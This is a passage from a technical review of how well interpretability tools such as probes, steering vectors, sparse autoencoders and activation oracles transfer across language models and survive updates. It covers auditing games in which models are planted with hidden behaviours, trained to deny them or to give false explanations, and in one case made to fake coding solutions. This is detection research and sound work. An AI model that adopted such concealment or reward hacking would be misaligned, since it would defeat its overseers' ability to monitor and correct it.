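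Vemula takes this as evidence that models need outliers, but the outlier may simply have been copied from the scratch stream. Everything in the protected stream arrives from there through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and at 290 million parameters the outlier was on coordinate 22 in both streams. Vemula's comparison model with query-key normalization also casts some doubt on the view that models need outliers. It reduced the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median from 28.3 to 6.8 and reached about the same perplexity.

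On balance, the evidence suggests that large outliers are a by-product of design, which is the point that matters most to auditors. Models need some way to switch attention heads off and control scale, but several designs do this with much smaller outliers. Existing models still rely heavily on their outliers, as the deletion results show, and these models will remain in use for years.

### Designs released in 2025 and 2026

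Released models already use several of these changes. In the table, the peaks for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 come from the survey of maximum activations described earlier, the Qwen3-Next figure comes from Qiu and colleagues, and the layer patterns come from Su and colleagues. A dash means there is no measurement in these studies.

| Model | Relevant change | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Normalizes block outputs, queries and keys | Peak of 696,320 at 27 billion parameters |
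| gpt-oss (2025) | Learned attention sinks | Conflicting measurements |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Gated attention, mixed with linear attention | Peak of 38.5 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | Mostly linear attention | Spikes before full attention layers |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated attention in every fourth layer, linear attention elsewhere | Peak of 956 at 9 billion parameters, with spikes before full attention layers |
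| Kimi K3 (2026) | Weighted choice among earlier blocks replaces the plain residual sum | – |
| Qwen3.8-Next (2026) | Wider residual stream with gated branches | – |

Qwen3-Next is the best example of a released model without massive activations, but its coordinate 1572 is still larger than the others on every token. Qiu and colleagues found persistent coordinates like this in all four large models they examined: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3. Gating attention may therefore remove the spikes that distort averages over tokens but leave the constant offsets that kill SAE features. Adding gates after normalization greatly reduced the persistent coordinate in a test model with 24.6 billion parameters and raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

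The evidence on gpt-oss is contradictory. Its learned sinks give attention heads somewhere to put unused weight, and Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappeared, but the earlier survey measured a peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers in their plots, which would make a spike in only a few layers look smaller but probably wouldn't hide one of that size. Resolving the contradiction would require running both measurements on the same texts.

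Hybrid models change where the spikes occur. In most of their layers, linear attention replaces the full comparison between tokens with a running summary of fixed size. Su and colleagues examined 12 released checkpoints with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, and found that spikes grew just before the full attention layers in all four families. In smaller test models with 1.3 billion parameters and full attention in every twelfth layer, activations in the layers between two spikes averaged only 7% to 27% of the spikes' height. With full attention in every third layer, they averaged 78% to 93%. Moving a probe by one layer could therefore take it from large spikes to almost none.

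The newest designs change the residual stream. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks. Each layer's input is a weighted combination of up to nine sources: the current block's running sum, summaries of completed blocks and the original token vector. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes several parallel branches, one of which preserves early outputs across many layers while three others carry more local information. Such models have no obvious equivalent of a single running sum, so the developer of a tool built to read one first has to decide what to read instead.

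Model families are therefore becoming less alike in structure, even as some lose their largest spikes. Most of the open models in the earlier comparisons shared one basic design, with a plain residual sum and full attention in every layer. Among the newer models, peaks range from 38.5 to 696,320, and where the spikes occur can depend on the layer schedule. The gated families should become easier to audit if the geometric view is right. But if differences in computation matter more, the new designs could make tools harder to transfer even without any outliers.

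### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Testing whether every good model needs outliers would require training two large models on trillions of tokens, one with the standard design and one with gates, and comparing them at each design's best learning rate. The comparison should include long texts, since deleting outliers does the most damage there. If the gated model performed as well without large outliers, the strong functional claim would be wrong. Deletion tests on current models should set outliers to their averages as well as to zero, because zeroing alone can't show whether a model needs the information an outlier carries or only a constant value.

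A cheaper experiment would be more useful to auditors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models have the same size and training data, but their largest activations range from 92 to 42,365. Researchers could train the same probes, steering vectors and SAEs on each model. If the tools worked equally well on all of them, outliers would be a poor explanation for why tools fail across model families. If performance fell as the outliers grew, the result would support the geometric view, which has not yet had a controlled test on language models.

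## What compressing or updating a single model does to its tools

Until someone runs that experiment, changing a single finished model offers a partial test. Quantization rounds the model's numbers without training it further, while fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) changes what it has learned. If tools depend on exact numerical detail, quantization should harm them. Fine-tuning should do more damage than quantization if the tools depend mainly on what the model has learned.

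### Probes after rounding and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated copies of the same models. Four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

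Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, which reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and training small matrices to add to them. QLoRA does the same after rounding the original weights to 4 bits. Each of the 2,520 cases in the table combines a model, a type of probe, an update, a layer and a training subset.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases losing 0.05 or more | Cases ending below 0.70 |
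|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (Qwen) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (Qwen) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information cases lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the XSTest cases. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may explain some of the difference. But training on refusals and safety left the XSTest probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its probe.

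The AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained XSTest probes on two sizes of Qwen2.5, then either quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, for ordinary probes and for their anchored probes, which represent a text by the angles between its activations and those of reference texts.

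| Model | Update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8-bit | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 256 examples | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 |

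Rounding hardly affected the larger model, and most of the loss in the smaller one came from a single layer. Fine-tuning did much more damage to both. These losses look worse than Duan's XSTest results, where the median change was only −0.005. But Duan's median covers all twelve updates, including the harmless ones, and one badly damaged layer could lower Bakker and Louizos's figures, which are averages over six layers.

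The anchored probes that combined six layers held up best, but the anchors may not be the reason. On the 7B model, anchored probes using one layer did worse than ordinary ones after fine-tuning. Training an ordinary probe on the same six layers would show whether the extra layers provide most of the protection.

### Moved, but still readable

A probe can fail after fine-tuning because the information it detects is gone or has moved. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in a sample of 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived.

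Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by fitting a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, the same kind of map that carries probes between model families. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, requiring only that a probe recover half the loss or reach an AUROC of 0.70, but typical results were much better. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts failed, as expected.

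*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports similar drift in a model still in training. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. A rotation undid only about half the drift, and undoing the rest required a map that also changed lengths or angles. Such mapping is easier here than between model families, because the two versions start from the same weights.

Heavy retraining doesn't always break a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to each base model's official chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 samples. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated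 by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A linear probe can still work after the direction between two classes has turned, because it responds only to the part of a vector that lies along its weights. If the direction turns by 30 degrees, 87% of the separation between the classes (cos 30°) remains along the old direction. For normally distributed scores, that would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.92. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

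So the amount of retraining doesn't determine the damage, since 800,000 samples did almost none here and Qwen2.5-7B lost 8 points after only 256 examples. One likely reason is that Tsatsos selected layers that separated the base model's training prompts well, while the other two studies used the same six layers throughout.

Whether a probe survives a change to its model also seems to depend on the property it detects. *NeuroFilter* (2026) moved privacy probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, and accuracy fell at most layers, though not at several later ones. Quantization left the same probes largely unaffected. The drop in accuracy after instruction tuning, like the fragility of Duan's personal-information probes, suggests that probes for narrow properties break more easily than probes for a broad one like harmfulness. But the probes that survived in Tsatsos's study also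 flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

### Steering vectors after rounding

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) made steering vectors for four models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, using the same pairs of example texts each time. The cosine similarity between the full-precision and 8-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998. For the 4-bit vectors it was 0.945 to 0.990, an angle of 8 to 19 degrees. At this precision, Llama-3.1-8B's vectors changed most (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma-2-9B's least (0.988 to 0.990).

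That order does not fit easily with a simple version of the geometric view. Activation vectors at the steered layer averaged 403 in length in Gemma and 9.4 in Llama, so the model with much longer vectors was disturbed less.

Bhandari and Wade also measured how much accuracy on mathematics problems the models lost when steered toward a given sentiment. In the three models tested, the loss was about the same at 8 bits as at full precision. The 4-bit result was inconclusive. Rounding Mistral-7B to 4 bits cut its accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, a larger drop than steering caused. Its steering vectors stayed similar despite this drop, so a stable vector doesn't guarantee that the model still works as it did.

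Bhandari and Wade made a new vector for each version, so their study doesn't test whether an old one can be reused. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested reuse in Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, using a steering method that pushes tokens in different directions depending on where their activations lie. Rounding the models to 4 bits changed the method's average push by 11% to 13% of its length. Even so, the version fitted to the full-precision models reduced toxicity in the 4-bit models about as well as one fitted to the 4-bit models themselves. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, reuse could still be modestly worse, by up to 14% of the toxicity that remains with an ordinary steering vector.

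### A noise floor for similarity

To tell whether rounding changed a direction, we need to know how similar two estimates of the same direction would be without rounding. A cosine of 0.99 between the directions before and after rounding means little without that baseline. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates it by splitting the examples into two halves and computing the direction from each half in the same unchanged model. The expected similarity of the two results is the noise floor.

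Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages of two classes are 30 apart. We have 100 examples per class, or 50 in each half. The error in each estimated direction then has a squared length of about 4,096 × (1/50 + 1/50), or 164. The squared length of the true difference is 900, so the expected cosine is roughly 900 / (900 + 164), or 0.85, although nobody has changed the model. With 1,000 examples per class, it rises to 0.98. In general,

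expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = n · ρ² / d

where n is the number of examples per class before the split, ρ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations of one coordinate, and d is the number of coordinates.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, the floor ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers. A published similarity in that range could therefore be due to the choice of examples alone.

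A model and its rounded copy are usually given the same prompts, so the two directions share much of their sampling error. Their similarity can therefore be higher than that of two directions computed from different prompts in the same model. With 89 prompts per class, Varshney found a similarity between the original and rounded models of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the examples had a similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random splits. The 4-bit result of 0.965 is well below that, so rounding probably changed the direction itself.

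Bhandari and Wade also reused the same texts at each precision, so shared error probably raised their similarities too. Llama's figures could be lower because rounding turned its directions further, or because its two classes were closer together, so any rounding noise had more effect. Comparing halves within each rounded model would distinguish these explanations. Until then, the ranking of Llama and Gemma is weak evidence about their geometry.

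A monitor may need a new threshold after quantization even if its AUROC stays the same. In Varshney's artificial data, shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC at 0.804 but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%.

### Features that rounding blurs

The evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is less reassuring. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through a model before and after rounding its weights, and applied a fixed SAE both times. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its old and new activations had a correlation above 0.9.

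| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features failed the test. An engineer who checked only perplexity would have approved the rounded model.

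Weak features were the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. An error of 1 matters little to a feature that reaches 50, but it can swamp one that never exceeds 2. An auditor who relies on a weak feature should therefore recheck it on the rounded model.

These results conflict less with the probe results than they seem to. At 6 bits, every failing Gemma feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded these features without destroying them. The survival test is also strict. By a rough calculation, if a probe's new scores had a correlation of 0.9 with its old ones, its AUROC would fall from 0.95 to about 0.91, a smaller drop than the 0.05 needed to count as a loss in the monitor study. The rounding was also cruder than the methods used in practice, which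 choose the rounded weights more carefully.

The Gemma figures may also be unreliable. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, while Pythia-70M's was about 68, although Gemma is some thirty times larger. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the vocabularies and text lengths differ, but such a high perplexity for the larger model suggests a problem with Gemma's input. A longer context lowered Gemma's perplexity to 46, and the improvement at 7 bits remained. However, the feature measurements came from the original set-up.

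### When a number format can't hold the activations

In one case, large activations broke a tool directly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in different number formats. Float16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent numbers above 65,504. Gemma's activations exceeded that limit, and every value recorded from the middle layer onward became an error code. Llama and Qwen didn't have this problem, and Gemma worked in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision but a much wider range.

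This difference between families comes entirely from the size of the activations. But it also stopped Gemma from producing any usable output, so an auditor would notice it immediately.

In the formats that worked, changing the format or the number of texts processed together altered only 0.076% of the sentiment and spam classifications made by probes that read the end of a prompt. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of classifications changed, although average accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of these changes occurred because tiny rounding differences led the model to generate different words. Where the generated tokens matched, only 0.15% of classifications changed.

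### Rounding compared with a change of architecture

For probes, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning favours the training view, but it is a weak test of the geometric view. Quantization leaves a model's outliers, offsets and vector lengths largely in place, and several of the quantization methods tested are specifically designed to preserve the effect of large values. A probe fitted to Qwen's spikes therefore receives much the same spikes after quantization, so its success is little evidence about whether the same probing method would work on Gemma.

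The two kinds of update also differ in size. Fine-tuning may do more damage because it moves the activations further, whatever the model has learned. None of these studies matched the sizes. A study could do so by adding random changes to the weights until the activations had moved as far as they do in fine-tuning, then comparing the probes. If the random changes did as much harm, learning would not be the explanation.

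The two main comparisons of quantization with fine-tuning are also limited to Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, so neither shows what these updates do to probes on a mixture-of-experts or hybrid model. Bhandari and Wade's results suggest that differences between model families can be much larger than those caused by quantization. In their tests, steering models to write longer or shorter answers worked reliably only at strengths between −4 and 4 on Mistral-7B, but between −200 and 200 on Gemma-2-9B. Rounding either model to 4 bits left its range almost unchanged.

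## Whether internal tools help auditors, and on which models

The studies described so far measure how well a tool answers a question the researcher already knew to ask, such as whether a text is deceptive. Auditors often don't know which behaviour to look for, so they can't label examples of it.

Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games. One group fine-tunes a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour tries to identify it with a given set of tools. Human investigators are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so recent studies mostly use AI agents. If an agent succeeds more often with a tool than without it, the tool is useful, at least to that agent.

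### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. They include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that appears to solve a problem only because it contains the test answers. Each behaviour went into four versions of the model, making 56 targets. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it.

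The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder form, the models imitated answers that a language model had edited to remove the confession. In the stricter form, they also learned from the original confessions, which were labelled as bad examples.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how much the five white-box tools (two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles) changed this success rate on average. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

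| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from white-box tools, in percentage points | Average success over all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 (40.2% to 46.9%) | 51.3% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Roughly 0 (about 34%) | – |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 | – |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | −3.8 | 22.2% |

All 56 targets are the same Llama model with small additions to its weights, so their outliers and vector lengths are presumably similar. Yet the same tools helped auditors on some targets and hindered them on others. This supports the training view, although black-box tools also did worse on the hardest targets.

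The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. They use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and they take the target out of its usual role. One does this by having the target continue plain text with no chat format. This tool reached 58.0% overall and 86.6% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents, but it needs more access than an ordinary chat interface gives.

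A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. On the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking generic coding questions. Steering toward honesty cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. In the autoencoder's best case, a model that opposed AI regulation, success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Activation oracles reached 14 on the same model, and one black-box tool reached 15. A more capable investigator might make better use of all these tools.

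AuditBench doesn't yet show which model families suit white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, but they checked only that the behaviours appeared and that the models rarely confessed. They did not run the investigator on these models. That experiment would be valuable, but someone would first have to choose new steering strengths for Qwen, because the researchers chose theirs, along with the filtering thresholds, by testing on Llama. The autoencoder they used also exists only for Llama.

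### Real signal or better questions

An auditor with a white-box tool may succeed only because the model would have revealed its behaviour anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding what the model would say about itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named irrelevant facts.

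An agent saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
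| Plus plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| No agent: search for matching decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it didn't, only the gradient methods helped. They measure how much the answer would change if the input changed slightly:

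importance of a fact = Σ |∂Δ/∂e_t|

Here Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", e_t is the input vector of token t, and the sum is over the tokens that state the fact. Relevance patching refines the same idea.

Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so they reflected the input and gave little information about the decision.

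A theorem in the paper limits how much any white-box tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor knows from the transcript and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats, a unit like the bit. If I is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most 10 percentage points. If the transcript contains everything the tool reports, the gain is zero.

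The method in the last row of the table uses no information from inside the model, yet it came within 3.1 points of relevance patching in every column, which makes the gradient result less impressive. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them. However, it was given the form of the rule, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

Gradients are still promising for work across model families. Like the Jacobian lens, they measure effects on the output, so a huge activation that later layers mostly ignore should not dominate them. They also don't require training a separate component. But Pando used only Gemma-2-2B, so it doesn't show whether the advantage carries over to other models.

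### Activation oracles

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the monitored model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. An auditor could ask it whether the model is hiding something, without choosing a probe in advance. The oracle is trained on one model's activations, so it can adapt to their usual lengths, but a different model needs its own oracle.

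Activation oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools in AuditBench and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports much worse results for the published Qwen3 oracles. These oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and when asked for details, they made them up. Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near an activation, so it can often answer by paraphrasing nearby text, a shortcut the paper calls text inversion.

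The researchers designed three tasks on which this shortcut can't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge, and mostly did so when asked about topics censored in Chinese models. Running the oracle with no activations would expose this.

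The AuditBench oracles read a Llama model and these read Qwen3 models, but the tasks were completely different, so the contrast in their results isn't evidence of a difference between model families.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that explains activations without needing to be asked questions about them. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector h into a short text. Another copy, cut off at the layer h came from, turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, on the theory that if the vector can be rebuilt from the text, the text must describe what the vector contains.

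The method removes differences in length completely. It rescales every activation vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a fixed constant before the verbalizer receives it. For vectors of length 1, the training error is

|h − ĥ|² = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

so only direction counts, and Gemma's very long vectors get the same treatment as Llama's short ones. Rescaling doesn't make a vector's directions vary more evenly, though. The autoencoders for Claude models reproduce 60% to 80% of the variance, and a concept that lies in a low-variance direction could be missing from the text with little effect on that score, as happened with sparse autoencoders on Qwen.

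Each natural language autoencoder fits one layer of one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the published autoencoders still work after the model is fine-tuned. The tests used four models, with 20 versions of each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The table shows how far the activations moved on prompts about the secret, where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts, and the change in the share of variance that the autoencoders reproduced.

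| Model and layer | Median movement, prompts about the secret | Change in share reproduced, same prompts | Change in share reproduced, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 32 | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 41 | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 53 | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Llama's activations moved furthest, and its autoencoder lost nearly three times as much reconstruction quality for the same movement as any of the others. But Llama is the largest of the four models, so we can't separate the effect of family from that of size. Its autoencoder had the best reconstruction to begin with, and even after the loss it did about as well as Qwen's did on the original Qwen. The Qwen autoencoder, however, was unusable on the heavily retrained Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5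 trillion additional tokens. An auditor would therefore have to train a new autoencoder for a new model, which requires access to the model's weights.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the method's texts kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the method also found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without it.

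The texts contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. This may be because the reconstruction score compares vectors and doesn't check whether the description is true, an objection raised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Lek, Xia and colleagues changed the training objective to account for all the activations that fit a given text, which slowed the growth of false claims on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

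Text inversion may be a problem here too. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads twelve neighbouring activations at once. Its texts contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the document, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The last twelve tokens alone reproduced 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full tool. A high score can therefore come largely from quoting the document, which the auditor already has.

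### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The most consistent results across families come from a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two at the middle layer:

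δ_j = mean(h_after − h_before)

They then translated δ_j into words and used it as a steering vector. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the translation included words such as "Culinary". When they steered this model with δ_j and asked it for a joke about a physicist, it wrote about cakes.

An agent that had these white-box results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most differences between models were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only Gemma-2-9B did modestly worse.

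The method avoids two of the geometric problems. Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, which probably includes most of any constant offset and first-token spike. The researchers also searched for the highest steering strength at which each model's output still made sense, so differences in vector length didn't matter.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give dangerous advice. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55, activation oracles 3.18, natural language autoencoders 2.67 and black-box questioning 1.80.

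An auditor who lacks the earlier version can't use the lens, because there is nothing to subtract. A model from another family can't replace it, because its coordinates are different, and the errors of a fitted map between families would probably be larger than the small change that fine-tuning makes. But the comparison model doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. For five planted sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the final model with the base model from before any chat training, so a published base model could be enough.

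The traces also depend on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training, which is much closer to a developer's normal training than 40,000 documents about cake are, left little or no readable trace.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Auditing games give misleading results about tools if the planted behaviours are unusually easy or hard to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models still behave like normal ones apart from the planted behaviour. In 80 of the Pando models, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Retraining them on the same hidden rules with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better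 and worse answers, repaired much of the damage.

The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models. In 19 small OLMo models with planted quirks, the lens also worked better where general knowledge was better preserved (rank correlation 0.76).

This isn't a general rule. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B and read the models with the Jacobian lens. For a racial bias, the lens found more relevant words in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For a gender bias, it found fewer in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). These correlations don't establish that damage to a model causes a tool to fail, but they show that two teams could rank the same tools differently on the same model family because they planted the behaviour differently.

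Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did not plant any behaviours. Their system looks for odd behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

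An agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. On both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, it predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but the natural language autoencoders' output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

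Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to uncover because their concepts stand out. A model trained to hide the word "gold" has the concept active even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. They also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

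The test covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and it excludes steering, which would come close to running the experiment itself. Within those limits, the tools failed on both model families, so a mismatch with one family's architecture is unlikely to be the main reason.

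## Auditing an unfamiliar or closed model

Auditors usually examine a new model with tools that others validated on a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model. The new model may have a different design, or its developer may let outsiders see only the text it outputs. Either way, a tool's record on other models is weak evidence that it will work on this one.

The evidence so far supports five steps: measure the activations, correct for what the measurements reveal, rebuild the tool, test it on behaviour planted in this model, and report how often the tool misses that behaviour. The studies covered these steps separately and did not run them as a sequence.

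### From measurement to a planted test

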